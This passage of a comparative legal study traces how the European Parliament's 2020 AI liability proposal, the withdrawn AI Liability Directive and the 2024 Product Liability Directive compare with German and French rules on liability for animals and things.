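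The European Parliament adopted its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* on 20 October 2020. The resolution still contains the general remark about animals, but compares the operator only to the owner of a car. Members gave no reason in the text for leaving out the comparison to a pet owner, so its removal does not prove that they rejected it. The adopted text refers to animals only as an example of existing law.

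The definition of the operator also moved away from that of the keeper. Voss defined the deployer as the person who decides on the use of the system, controls the risk and benefits from the operation. In the adopted definition, the frontend operator only has to benefit from the operation and exercise "a degree of control" over the risk. Voss wanted backend operators to fall under the same rules as producers, but Parliament included them among the operators unless product liability already covered them.

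Parliament also did not follow the experts on cases with several operators. Each would be liable to the victim for the whole damage, and they would then divide it among themselves according to their degree of control. This is easier for the victim and closer to the German treatment of keeper and guardian than to French custody.

### Two tiers of liability

The European Parliament attached a full draft regulation to its request. It would make operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, even if they had been careful or the system had acted autonomously, except in cases of force majeure. A system would be high-risk if, when operating autonomously, it could cause significant harm "in a manner that is random" and beyond what one can reasonably expect. An annex would list all such systems, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months.

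For all other systems, the law would presume the operator's fault. Operators could rebut the presumption by proving that they had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. They could also rebut it by proving that someone had activated the system without their knowledge, even though they had taken all reasonable precautions. Force majeure would excuse them, but again they could not escape liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously.

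This resembles the division between luxury animals and working animals in the two sentences of § 833. The list in the annex also fits the German principle that strict liability needs an express decision by the legislature. But Parliament used the car owner as its comparison, not the animal keeper, and the resemblance does not prove that it borrowed from § 833.

The two systems also divide their cases differently, and the results can be almost opposite. German law makes strict liability the general rule for animals, with an exception for those that serve the keeper's economic purposes. Parliament's draft makes presumed fault the general rule and applies strict liability to systems that endanger others. Under German law, a family is strictly liable for its dog, but a farmer is not strictly liable for his cattle. Under the draft, a company's heavy delivery robot would likely be on the list of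 systems subject to strict liability, while a family's robot vacuum cleaner would not.

Parliament's rules would also have been easier on operators in some respects. They would have limited compensation to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property, shared among all victims of the same accident, whereas § 833 has no upper limit. In return, operators of high-risk systems would have had to carry insurance. Operators of other systems would have had a checklist for showing care, which keepers of working animals lack. Courts would have presumed that an operator had selected a system carefully if it carried a certificate, and had maintained it properly if all the producer's updates were installed.

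Parliament was stricter than the BGH on outside interference. If a hacker had altered an unlisted system and the victim could not trace the hacker, or the hacker could not pay, the operator would have been liable. Under the BGH's 1990 judgment, a keeper is not liable if burglars chase a horse on to a motorway.

Parliament also proposed an exception for unlisted systems that had repeatedly caused serious harm. Their operators would be strictly liable even before the Commission had assessed the system. This resembles the English rule on animals whose keepers know they are dangerous. But a machine's record may be more informative than an animal's, because many identical machines can run the same software.

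### What became law

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive instead of the regulation that Parliament had requested. The directive would have kept fault liability but made fault easier to establish. It would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission left compulsory insurance and strict liability for operators to a later review. In 2025 it withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

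The new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, did become law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose it, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It replaces the 1985 directive and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It thus goes further than the French reform drafts, which limit liability for things to tangible things.

The directive makes manufacturers liable for defects that arise after the sale if the product is still under their control, for example because they supply its updates. It therefore covers part of what the experts intended for backend operators. The experts wanted to abolish the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product was sold, but the directive keeps this defence and allows member states to depart from it. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity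 makes proof excessively difficult.

Product liability still requires a defect, so a manufacturer is not liable merely because its machine hurt someone, whereas the keeper of a pet is liable even if nothing is wrong with the animal. Germany's product liability rules are in a separate statute, the Produkthaftungsgesetz, and France's are in articles 1245 and following of the Code civil. Transposition therefore concerns those provisions and not § 833 or article 1243.

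The directive leaves the liability of the person who runs the machine to national law. If a non-defective delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, liability therefore still depends on custody in France and on fault in Germany. In July 2025, in another study for Parliament, Bertolini urged the EU to adopt strict liability for high-risk systems and to make a single operator liable to the victim.
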